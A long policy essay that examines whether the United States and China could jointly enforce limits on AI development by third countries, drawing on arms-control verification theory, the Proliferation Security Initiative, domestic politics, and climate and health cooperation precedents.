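Epoch AI estimated the computing power at Horinger partly from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and an attacker could use the same pictures to choose which equipment to destroy. But both powers already photograph each other's territory, so joint policing would add little to that danger. Putting people on the ground would add more, because they can see where the power lines enter a building and who controls access to the machines. The draft treaty also commits the United States and China to using their own intelligence services to check compliance. If either then caught a spy, it could not easily tell whether the spy had been looking for violations or for targets.

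Chip supply is the closest of the five to Jervis's fort, because a state can refuse to sell chips without entering anyone's territory. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC in Taiwan makes them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States already uses its influence over this supply chain against China, so China knows what this influence can do and has begun to build its own supply. The draft treaty would weaken that protection by monitoring or closing chip factories, which would have to include the ones that supply Huawei.

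Limits built into chips could be more dangerous. Scher and colleagues want engineers to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that can detect whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. A mechanism that only reports on the chip's work mainly threatens secrets, but whoever controlled one that accepts outside commands could turn off a rival's chips in a crisis. Beijing already worries about this. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any. Inspection could not easily settle such a dispute, because a chip has billions of transistors and a hidden circuit might stay inactive until it received a signal.

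The problem is worse for cyber operations. To stop a project in Brazil at short notice, an intruder would need to be inside its network beforehand, probably through a flaw in software that American and Chinese companies also use. If the partner could see these preparations at all, they would therefore look just like preparations for an attack. Jervis considered weapons that depend on surprise almost always offensive. Working together might make matters worse, since two agencies planning a joint intrusion would show each other their methods. Each could then fix its own systems and use what it had learned against the other.

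Allowing strikes would threaten the partner less than it might seem, because both powers already have missiles and aircraft that could destroy a data centre. The greater danger would come during a strike, when Chinese aircraft heading for a laboratory in Taiwan, or American ones heading for a site in North Korea, might look like the start of a war. The draft treaty would require attackers to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the forbidden work had ended, but a partner watching the aircraft on radar would have to trust them to comply. Advance notice would help, but it would also give the partner time to warn a target under its protection.

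### When inspectors see too much

Inspectors could calm some of these fears, but they could also collect the information an attacker needs. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. Often no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

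A much simpler version of their model shows why. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. Suppose cheating gains a state 6 if nobody notices and costs it 4 if someone does. It has no reason to cheat when

$$6(1-d) \le 4d, \quad \text{that is, when } d \ge 0.6.$$

Suppose the agreement is worth 4 to the inspecting state, and the military secrets its inspectors pick up would be worth 5*d* if it broke the agreement to use them, where *d* is the level of inspection. The state will keep the agreement only if 5*d* ≤ 4, so *d* can be at most 0.8, and any level between 0.6 and 0.8 will work. If the secrets were worth 8*d* instead, the upper limit would fall to 0.5, below the lower limit of 0.6, and no agreement would be possible.

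Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed no useful secrets, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A state could allow enough monitoring to make cheating hopeless, so its rival would not need to trust it.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA reportedly placed its own people in the inspection teams. Inspectors who learned enough to clear Iraq would also have learned how to reach Saddam. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide. Washington could make the same mistake if Beijing refused to open a military data centre.

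Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would expose what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". The Washington Naval Treaty avoided the problem because spies and newspapers could count battleships without anyone's permission.

The negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s are a better test, because the countries and weapons stayed the same while the inspections changed. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place. Moscow rejected the proposal, and Washington eventually decided it could not accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Americans knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations.

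But the Soviet leadership had also changed, and its new members decided that the armed forces opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. Vaynman has since written a book about such changes. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* describes its argument that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. So the trade-off between transparency and security is real, but how severe it looks depends partly on who is in charge.

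AI does badly on both requirements. Cheating could be quick, and it would use the same chips as permitted work. Inspectors would therefore need to look often and closely, and they would see a great deal. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a run large enough to need approval would have to hand over its code and data, or let inspectors examine the data on site, and both an American and a Chinese inspector would have to agree to the run. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of stealing American methods. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian companies own the sites and the press is free. That describes most American data centres, but the most important secret at an AI site may be the company's own methods.

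Stricter rules can sometimes make inspections less intrusive. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to verify than a ban on military ones but would have ruined their economies. Scher and colleagues' ban on undeclared chip clusters, whatever they are computing, is a milder version of this approach. Such bans burden legitimate users, and states want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian uses, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception*.

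Sharing intelligence about third parties creates a similar problem, because evidence often reveals how a government obtained it. Suppose American agents learn of a forbidden training run by tapping a cable in Southeast Asia. If Washington shows Beijing the messages, Beijing learns which cable to avoid. If Washington withholds them, Beijing has to act against a possible client state on a rival's word. The safest course may be to tell the partner where to look and let it collect its own evidence, as Moscow did with the Kalahari test site in 1977. That works for finding a large building, but less well for finding a few engineers working on better training methods.

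### Why China stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on an American tip, stopped the *So San*, a ship carrying 15 North Korean missiles to Yemen. The boarding was legal, but nobody had the authority to seize the cargo, so the ship sailed on. Partly in response, George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003 (Nikitin, 2018, *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*). Its members promise to help stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods.

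The Proliferation Security Initiative has no secretariat and creates no new legal powers. Its members agree to review their own laws, practise interceptions together and seriously consider letting others board ships that fly their flags. By 2018, 105 countries had joined, but China had not. The United States had also signed boarding agreements with 11 countries, which typically had two hours to refuse a request to board.

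Chinese officials said they shared the PSI's aims but objected to its methods. In an early interview with the *Washington Post*, carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Liu Jieyi, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that boarding ships could lead to a military confrontation and that the intelligence behind a search might be wrong. He compared the plan to shooting a mosquito with a cannon. He also complained that Washington had punished Chinese companies without telling Beijing what they had done, so it could not investigate them. In December 2003 another official mentioned international concerns about the PSI's "legitimacy, effectiveness and impact", according to China Daily's *FM stresses nation's proliferation stance* (2003). Liu's successor, Zhang Yan, said in 2005 that the main obstacle was that the PSI had not ruled out interceptions beyond existing international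 law.

China had reason to fear bad intelligence. In 1993 Washington accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The legal objection is less convincing as a full explanation, because Russia, another rival of the United States, joined the PSI. Lanfranco (2005) suggests in *China Won't Sign On To PSI* that China also stayed out because North Korea, an obvious target, depended heavily on it. Beijing probably disliked both the precedent of American-led searches at sea and the prospect of helping to search a client's ships.

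China cooperated in other ways. In July 2003 it joined an American program to screen containers bound for the United States while they were still in Chinese ports, starting with Shanghai and Shenzhen. In April 2004 it voted for a UN Security Council resolution that called on all states to keep such weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. The following month it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports. It also passed stricter export laws, which an American spokesman welcomed in 2003, but he said that the question was now enforcement.

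Chinese representatives attended a PSI workshop in May 2008. *China's Reaction* (U.S. Embassy in Beijing, 2008) reports that two months later a Chinese official told American diplomats that Beijing's position had not changed, but that staying outside the PSI had not prevented cooperation. The limits of that cooperation were already clear after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, when China voted for UN sanctions but objected to cargo inspections. Chinese customs officers reportedly checked border traffic more carefully for a time, but China took no part in interceptions at sea.

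Joint policing of AI would give Beijing an equal say in whom to stop, which the PSI did not. Its refusal to join in 2003 therefore does not mean that it would reject a partnership with the United States alone. But Beijing would probably accept export controls and checks on its own territory long before it accepted raids in other countries.

### Making the tools less threatening

The simplest remedy is to limit enforcement to denying supplies. The two powers would refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to offenders and agree not to use cyberattacks or force. Countries have used export controls for years, although smuggling and rented computing power have weakened them. No one has tested whether Washington and Beijing could run such controls together, since the existing ones are largely aimed at China. Denying supplies would also come too late for a project that already had its chips,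 and it would do nothing about a published model.

Another remedy is to build tools that work only if both powers agree. If a chip needed a code from each government to run, either could stop the other's chips by withholding its code. The draft treaty's approval rule has the same weakness, because an American inspector could block a permitted Chinese training run by refusing to sign. Requiring both codes to shut a chip down would be safer for policing, since neither government could shut down the other's chips alone, though each could still protect a client state by withholding its code. Nobody appears to have tested such a lock between rivals, and each side would still have to convince the other that the chip had no secret third code.

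The powers could instead hand inspections to a third party, which would report only whether a site had broken the rules. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the trade-off in principle, but only if both sides trusted the inspectors to be honest and to keep out spies, which the Iraqi case makes hard to assume. The evidence from chemical weapons is more encouraging. By July 2025, China had received more than 726 inspections by the international body that enforces the ban, according to *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures*, from the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. No comparable body exists for AI. The technical staff in Scher and colleagues' plan would pass their findings to both governments, so they would not keep secrets as Coe and Vaynman's inspectors would.

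The last possibility is to find AI's equivalent of the missile sensor. MIRI's summary mentions one candidate, a limit on how fast chips can exchange data. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, but many permitted uses do not. An inspector could check the connections between the machines without reading any code. Baker and colleagues describe hardware checks that are also candidates, but these need much more work. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, the arrangement most likely to reveal too much.

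## What would politics at home allow each government to do?

Both governments could probably exchange safety methods and pursue criminals together without much trouble at home. Limiting their own companies would be harder, and acting against a friendly country at the other's request would be hardest of all. An American president has to contend with Congress, the courts and the next election. China's leaders don't face those constraints, but they depend on ministries and local governments with interests of their own. They have also spent years telling developing countries that nobody should hold back those countries' technology.

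### Treaties, spending bans and secrets

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. A treaty banning all nuclear tests got only 48 votes in 1999. Presidents therefore make most international agreements without the Senate, but a 1961 law bars them from committing the country to significant limits on its armed forces or weapons except by treaty or with Congress's approval. Nobody knows whether the law would cover a freeze on AI, most of which is civilian, though opponents would surely argue that it does.

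A president would probably also need a new law to hold American companies to a training cap for decades. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February 2026 suggests that emergency powers would be a weak legal basis for such a cap. Congress is already considering bills to regulate the industry. A new law would help even if it did not mention China, because the US government cannot promise to keep to a cap until it has the power to enforce one on its own companies.

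Congress can also stop cooperation by refusing to pay for it. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman, put a ban on space cooperation with China into an annual spending law, and Congress has kept renewing it. The Wolf Amendment bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral work with China unless they certify to Congress in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the activity would not leak sensitive technology or involve officials implicated in human rights abuses.

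The ban has stopped more than its text requires. In 2013 a NASA centre turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets. After American astronomers threatened a boycott, NASA admitted that the ban did not apply to multinational meetings. The exception does work, but slowly. NASA did not clear American researchers to apply for Moon rocks from a Chinese probe until late 2023, three years after the probe had brought them back.

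The amendment was first tested in May 2011, when John Holdren, who ran the White House science office, met Chinese officials despite it. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not stop a president's envoys from conducting diplomacy, but Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. Congress then cut the office's budget by roughly a third. The office now helps make AI policy under Michael Kratsios. The ban does not cover the Treasury, which has led the AI talks, but a similar ban covering the government's AI testers could end an exchange of testing methods before it produced anything.

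Washington would also face limits on sharing intelligence. A 1999 law bars the Pentagon from contacts with China's armed forces that would create a security risk by exposing American surveillance operations or classified information. Allies supply some of Washington's intelligence and normally have to agree before Washington shares it. An ally is unlikely to agree if the evidence concerns its own project. Officials could still declassify a single picture or tip, as they did for Chinese police in drug cases, but a permanent joint search would be much harder to arrange.

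### What members of Congress say and what they vote for

Opinion on talking to Beijing does not divide neatly by party. In May Semafor asked three senators about the planned dialogue. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, wanted talks to reach some international agreement on AI's limits. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and expected it to steal intellectual property. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that another Republican, Steve Daines, was due to lead a bipartisan delegation to Shanghai and Beijing before that month's summit.

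Democrats asked for more before Xi's visit in September. Seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause in developing it, IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported. They also wanted technical means of verifying any agreement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. In a letter, 29 House Democrats listed four aims for the talks, including addressing the spread of advanced AI "to third parties", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). That aim comes close to joint policing, though the published summary of the letter proposes no means of enforcement.

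Republicans were more guarded. KSL's *What Republicans want — and don't want — to see from Trump's meeting* (2026) quotes John Curtis of Utah as "cautiously" supportive, as long as Trump did not make decisions off the cuff. John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted Trump to answer "hell no" to any Chinese request to stop helping Taiwan. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a June hearing at which both parties made clear that they want to stay ahead of China. That goal is compatible with talks about safety but much less so with a freeze.

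Democrats' support for talks has not made them more willing to accept concessions. On the day the senators' letter became public, Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Democrats can consistently want both common safety rules and fewer chip sales. But if Beijing's terms for a freeze included chips, a president could expect attacks from the party that had asked for the agreement.

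Three bills would tighten the chip controls, and all three are in the annual defence bill that House Republicans released on 8 December.

| Bill | What it would do | What it would mean for joint policing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports | Washington could no longer freely offer chips in exchange for restraint |
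| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking on advanced chips and reports of diversion | Chips would be easier to find, but only Washington would control the data |
| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling China certain chipmaking equipment | Congress would be coercing allies, but against China |

The bill could pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia got a similar measure removed from the defence bill with the White House's support. A president can therefore hold Congress back for a time, but vetoing a defence bill is risky. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto within days.

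A scandal at Nvidia made this year's controls harder to resist. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that American prosecutors are investigating over chip smuggling. American officials allege that the former executive has links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told Congress that he had shared nothing sensitive. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the revelations gave the three measures momentum. In early December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

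But the support predated the scandal. A House committee had approved a version of the tracking bill by 42 votes to 0 in March. The scandal's main effect was probably to discredit the most influential opponent of the controls. It may also make officials warier of private contacts with their Chinese counterparts, and joint policing would require many such contacts.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Gregory Meeks and Maria Cantwell, who signed the September letters, are their party's senior members on the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Commerce committees, so they would normally become chairs. That should help keep the dialogue going. Democrats also want the chip controls, so the change in control will not loosen them. A treaty would still need Republican votes.

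Public opinion constrains the US government less than Congress does. In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 2,148 American adults how the United States should deal with the rise of China's power. Fifty-three per cent chose "friendly cooperation and engagement" over actively working to limit that power, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. The question did not mention AI. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults that spring, 80 per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Voters might therefore accept common rules more readily than the loss of the American lead. Neither survey measured how they would react if Washington punished an ally for Beijing's benefit.

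### The next president

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a successor could abandon any deal he made. Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, three years after Barack Obama's government negotiated it. Senate consent offers only limited protection. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Trump withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

A 20-year freeze would have to survive five US presidential elections. If the agreement had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving all five, just above the starting case's trust threshold of 57 per cent. If the chance for each election were 85 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with odds like these Beijing might hesitate even if it fully trusted the current president.

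China's leadership changes less often than America's, but it can also reverse course, as it did in 2022 when it suspended cooperation with the United States on drug control. Washington would have no election date to help it anticipate when that might happen.

### Who decides in Beijing?

Xi and a few other Communist Party leaders make the important decisions. Party commissions coordinate policy on foreign affairs, national security, the internet and science, and ministries carry it out. Outsiders see little of the debate, so they mostly have to infer each agency's preferences from its responsibilities.

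China's Ministry of State Security hunts spies, so it would probably object to foreign inspectors. The industry ministry and the national planning agency promote Chinese chips and data centres, and would dislike a cap on either. The commerce ministry runs export controls, so it would have to cut off foreign offenders, including customers of Chinese companies. The police ministry has the most practice at cooperating with the United States, because it already works with American officers on drugs and online fraud.

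Chinese law also restricts cooperation. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign law-enforcement agency without official approval. This restriction resembles the American limits on sharing, except that China's leadership can lift it at will. Xi could settle most of the legal questions on the Chinese side himself, but many on the American side would remain open after a decision by Trump.

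Carrying out the decision is harder. Local officials have long advanced their careers by delivering investment and growth, and a large data centre brings investment. When Beijing made clean air a priority, some officials falsified pollution data. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air monitors to improve the readings, and a court later jailed them. Compliance improved when Beijing sent inspection teams that did not answer to local governments. A local government might similarly falsify evidence to protect an illegal training run, and Washington would find it hard to tell whether the central government had planned the deception.

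China often enforces rules through campaigns, in which Beijing names a target and agencies concentrate on it for a few months. Writing in Chinese in 2012, the sociologist Zhou Xueguang explained campaigns as a way for the central government to interrupt a bureaucracy whose ordinary routines have failed. In April 2025 the internet regulator began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and by June it reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products. But when a campaign ends, officials move on to the next priority.

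Suppose inspectors catch 80 per cent of violations during a three-month campaign and 30 per cent in the rest of the year. If violations are spread evenly, they catch about 43 per cent overall, but offenders who wait for the campaign to end face only a 30 per cent chance of being caught. Washington would overrate Beijing's effort if it looked only during the campaign, so it would need to spread any planted test cases over the whole year. Campaigns are a poor way to enforce a freeze, because someone has to keep searching after the first illegal projects have closed.

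### Self-reliance and the developing world

In October 2020 the party's Central Committee made self-reliance in science and technology a strategic support for national development. According to the official Chinese account, Xi applied this doctrine to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, where he called for China to master AI chips and basic software. He also asked for systems to monitor AI's risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Beijing can therefore present safety work as its own policy, but a freeze that left China dependent on American chips would contradict the doctrine.

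China's self-reliance may also reduce what Washington can offer. According to Roll Call, Nvidia said the licences it received in May to sell H200 chips in China had drawn little interest, and these sales brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Beijing may have steered buyers towards Chinese chips, or buyers may have wanted chips newer than the H200.

Helping to police poorer countries would also expose Beijing to charges of hypocrisy. The AI governance initiative that Xi launched in October 2023 opposes both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI and the use of technological monopolies to create barriers to development. In 2024 China sponsored a UN resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI, and more than 140 states co-sponsored it. If Beijing then helped Washington cut off chips to Indonesia or Brazil, both could cite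 China's own statements against it. No Chinese official appears to have spelled out this risk, but it follows from the promises.

A UN mandate would make such action easier to defend, as it did when China voted for sanctions on North Korea. But Russia can veto one, and negotiating it might take longer than a training run.

### Can two leaders override all this?

The Shenzhen summit showed the limits of personal diplomacy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But the meeting brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*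 (EconoTimes, 2026). Washington had released its curbs on rented computing three days before the meeting.

Beijing could infer little from Trump's warmth towards Xi about what the US government would do next, whether or not his administration was divided over the curbs. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing blamed the curbs on such divisions. That would give Xi a reason to stay close to Trump and work around the hawks. But this reading is doubtful, because Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sat beside Trump at the summit, and their agencies had helped to draft the curbs. Trump more likely wanted both the friendship and the curbs.

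Leaders have done better with decisions that needed an order from only one of them, as when Xi promised in 2018 to control fentanyl drugs as a class. Trump could similarly order his officials to share a warning about a dangerous model, but neither leader could deliver years of steady enforcement just by ordering it.

### Acting against one's own friends

Some of these barriers would obstruct almost any AI agreement, while others matter mainly when one government asks the other to act against a friendly country.

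| Request | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange safety methods | The president can agree alone unless Congress bans the spending | Easy once the leadership approves |
| Catch criminals who use AI | Popular, though agencies would guard their sources | The police ministry already does similar work |
| Limit its own AI projects | Probably needs a law, and perhaps a treaty | The party can order it, but local governments may evade it |
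| Press a friendly country | Legal powers exist, but Congress and allies would resist | Conflicts with its promises to developing countries and its ties with Russia |

In the last case, American law is surprisingly permissive. A president can already withhold chips from a Gulf state or a Japanese company without a treaty. Congress is also willing to coerce allies. Under the Match Act, the United States would impose its own controls on an allied country's companies if that country's government did not restrict its chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML. But the bill's supporters can tell voters that the pressure weakens China. Under joint policing, they would have to put similar pressure on an ally partly for China's sake, which would be far harder to defend, especially if the project were in Taiwan.

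A president might avoid criticism for helping Beijing by never mentioning China. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down a reactor that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Beijing benefited as much as anyone, but no American politician had to defend helping it. However, Beijing had no part in the pressure and little means of judging how thorough it was. Under a joint agreement, Washington would have to give Beijing records of what it had done, and those records could leak to Congress.

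## Have shared dangers overcome US–China rivalry before?

The United States and China have cooperated on climate change and pandemics, but mostly by making promises or acting separately at home. They have rarely pressed a third party together over either danger, and they have never jointly punished one.

Hopes for US–China cooperation on AI often rest on this history. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (GCSP, 2026), Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that a shared sense of threat "may be sufficient to bring even strategic rivals to the table". His precedents include climate change and infectious disease. But joint policing requires much more than talks. It involves joint pressure, in which both governments use their influence to change what someone else does and may lose money and a friendly country's support as a result. In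 parallel action, each government changes only its own policies, perhaps by agreement with the other.

### Climate promises, made and dropped

Before 2014 the United States and China each used the other as an excuse not to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Congress would not accept the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 because it set no targets for China, and China would not take on obligations while the United States did nothing. Kelly Sims Gallagher, a former White House climate adviser, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that some people called this standoff a suicide pact.

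In February 2014 the American secretary of state, John Kerry, and his climate envoy, Todd Stern, proposed that the two presidents announce their national climate targets together. Stern says in the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern* (2019) that the negotiations took about nine months and never leaked. Neither president wanted to appear with the other to announce a weak target, so each side had to be comfortable with the other's number. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the targets in Beijing that November.

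Stern considers the announcement the most important step towards the Paris Agreement of 2015. In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, he says it gave other governments confidence, and that more than 180 countries had submitted targets by the time they met in Paris. He negotiated the announcement, so he may overrate it, and a UN conference had asked every country for a target a year earlier. But the United States and China clearly helped. They joined the agreement on the same day in September 2016. To take effect, it needed 55 countries producing 55 per cent of the world's emissions, and these two produced about 38 per cent. It took effect two months later.

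By then Donald Trump was days from winning the presidency. He announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement, and Joe Biden rejoined it in February 2021. That November, at a UN conference in Glasgow, the two countries issued a new declaration, but little came of it as wider relations worsened, according to CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation*. Beijing suspended climate talks and drug cooperation over Taiwan in August 2022. The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, and the drug cooperation resumed a year later. In November 2023 the two climate envoys agreed on the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis*.

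| Agreement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Joint announcement, 2014 | Cut emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025 | Stop CO2 emissions rising by around 2030 and get about 20% of energy from non-fossil sources |
| Glasgow declaration, 2021 | Make electricity carbon-free by 2035 | Start reducing coal use in 2026–30 and write a national methane plan |
| Sunnylands statement, 2023 | Cover all greenhouse gases in its 2035 target | Cover all greenhouse gases in its 2035 target |

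Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month his administration also said it would leave the 1992 convention on which the agreement rests. The 2026 UN climate conference, in Turkey, ended on 22 November without an overall agreement. The EU and Pacific island states rejected the final text because it did not directly mention fossil fuels, according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026). Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026) reported that three days before the conference ended, at the Shenzhen summit, the United States and China had joined Russia in promising to produce more refined oil.

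### Did emissions follow the diplomacy?

Emissions have followed domestic interests more closely than the state of the talks. In 2025 American greenhouse gas emissions rose by 2.4 per cent, to 18 per cent below their 2005 level, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. That was about two-thirds of the cut at the low end of the range Obama had promised. Most of the reduction came from burning less coal, which power companies replaced first with cheap natural gas and later with renewables, TerraDaily reported. Obama's main rule for cutting power-plant emissions never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016. In 2025 gas became more expensive, partly because data centres needed more electricity, and coal generation rose by 13 per cent, according to StratNews Global.

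China's CO2 emissions were flat or falling for 21 months from March 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months*. This trend began four months after the Sunnylands statement, but wind and solar farms take longer than that to plan and build, and the trend continued after Washington had abandoned the effort. China had its own reasons to build wind and solar farms, including air pollution in its cities, dependence on imported oil and an industry that exports solar panels worldwide. It also missed its own target of cutting emissions per unit of GDP by 18 per cent between 2020 and 2025, achieving a cut of 12 per cent.

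The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuel emissions will fall this year by 0.9 per cent in China and 1.3 per cent in the United States, while the two governments are doing almost nothing together on climate.

Diplomacy still had some effect. In September 2025 China published its first target covering all greenhouse gases across its whole economy, as it had agreed to do at Sunnylands, although the United States had by then lost interest. The target was modest, a cut of 7 to 10 per cent from peak emissions by 2035. The agreement probably had more influence on what the target covered than on its size.

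### Pressing India over coolants

The United States and China came closest to jointly pressuring a third party over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in air conditioners and refrigerators. Chemical companies adopted HFCs to spare the ozone layer, but the gases trap a lot of heat. In June 2013 Obama and Xi agreed to work together "and with other countries" to phase down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. A worldwide phase-down could avoid emissions equivalent to about 90 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2050, according to the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013).

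India was the main obstacle. China and India had coordinated their positions under the Montreal Protocol for decades, and China had supported roughly half of India's interventions in the HFC talks. Drawing on interviews and observation at the negotiations, Yang (2023) found in *Growing Apart* that this support dropped to zero at the first annual meeting after China's agreement with Obama. Indian officials felt betrayed. Meanwhile, Washington linked possible investment in India's power sector to an agreement on climate. In September 2014, under a new prime minister, Narendra Modi, India accepted that the treaty could cover HFCs.

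India then proposed that developing countries should not have to freeze their HFC use until 2031. NRDC's *Vienna HFC Talks* reported that India was still holding to that date in July 2016, when China and most other countries were showing flexibility. In October, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed that China and most developing countries would freeze their use in 2024, while India and nine others would have until 2028. The last night's bargaining was between India and the United States, according to Dialogue Earth, and China does not seem to have taken part.

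Washington pressed India, and Beijing helped by no longer giving it diplomatic cover. This limited kind of joint pressure could be useful for policing AI, because a patron that merely stopped defending a client's AI project would remove a large obstacle. But India was not China's client, and Beijing gave up little by leaving it isolated.

Yang doubts that outside pressure was the main cause even here. China's makers of HFCs and air conditioners exported to rich countries that were already tightening their rules, so they began adapting early. Indian manufacturers sold mainly at home and wanted more time. In Yang's account, Indians changed their minds chiefly because they suspected India would miss out on markets, technology and financial help. But industry interests do not fully explain China's position either. Sectors making up 71 per cent of the HFC industry by volume had wanted a freeze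 between 2027 and 2029, or at least after 2024, and Beijing agreed to an earlier date than they wanted.

The Kigali agreement also penalizes countries that stay out, by requiring its members to stop trading HFCs with them from 2033. The US Senate approved the agreement by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, the month after Beijing broke off the climate talks. American chemical companies had lobbied for it because they made the substitutes for HFCs.

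On carbon dioxide, a much larger problem, the two powers have not acted together against any big emitter. India's emissions will probably rise by 4.4 per cent this year, according to the Global Carbon Project. At Glasgow in 2021 China backed India's last-minute demand to "phase down" coal instead of phasing it out, and the United States accepted it. At Sunnylands the two governments invited other countries to a summit on methane and promised to enforce their own bans on illegally logged timber. The timber promise does concern what foreigners do, but each country would police its own imports.

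The United States and China have cooperated more forcefully to resist climate regulation. When they did coerce a third party over climate change, it was to protect their own companies. In February 2012 both joined 21 other governments in signing a declaration in Moscow against an EU plan to charge foreign airlines for their emissions. Beijing barred its airlines from complying without permission, and Congress passed a law allowing the transport secretary to bar US airlines from complying. The EU suspended the charge on long-haul flights.

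### From SARS to Covid-19

China hid the extent of the SARS outbreak for months in 2002–03, and the disease killed 774 people worldwide. The embarrassment led China to work more closely with the United States. In 2005 the two governments set up a joint program on emerging infectious diseases, and the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built up an office in Beijing. The arrangement seems to have worked in 2013, when a new bird flu, H7N9, appeared in eastern China. Chinese scientists quickly published its genetic sequence, and the CDC had a sample of the virus within two weeks of the first official report.

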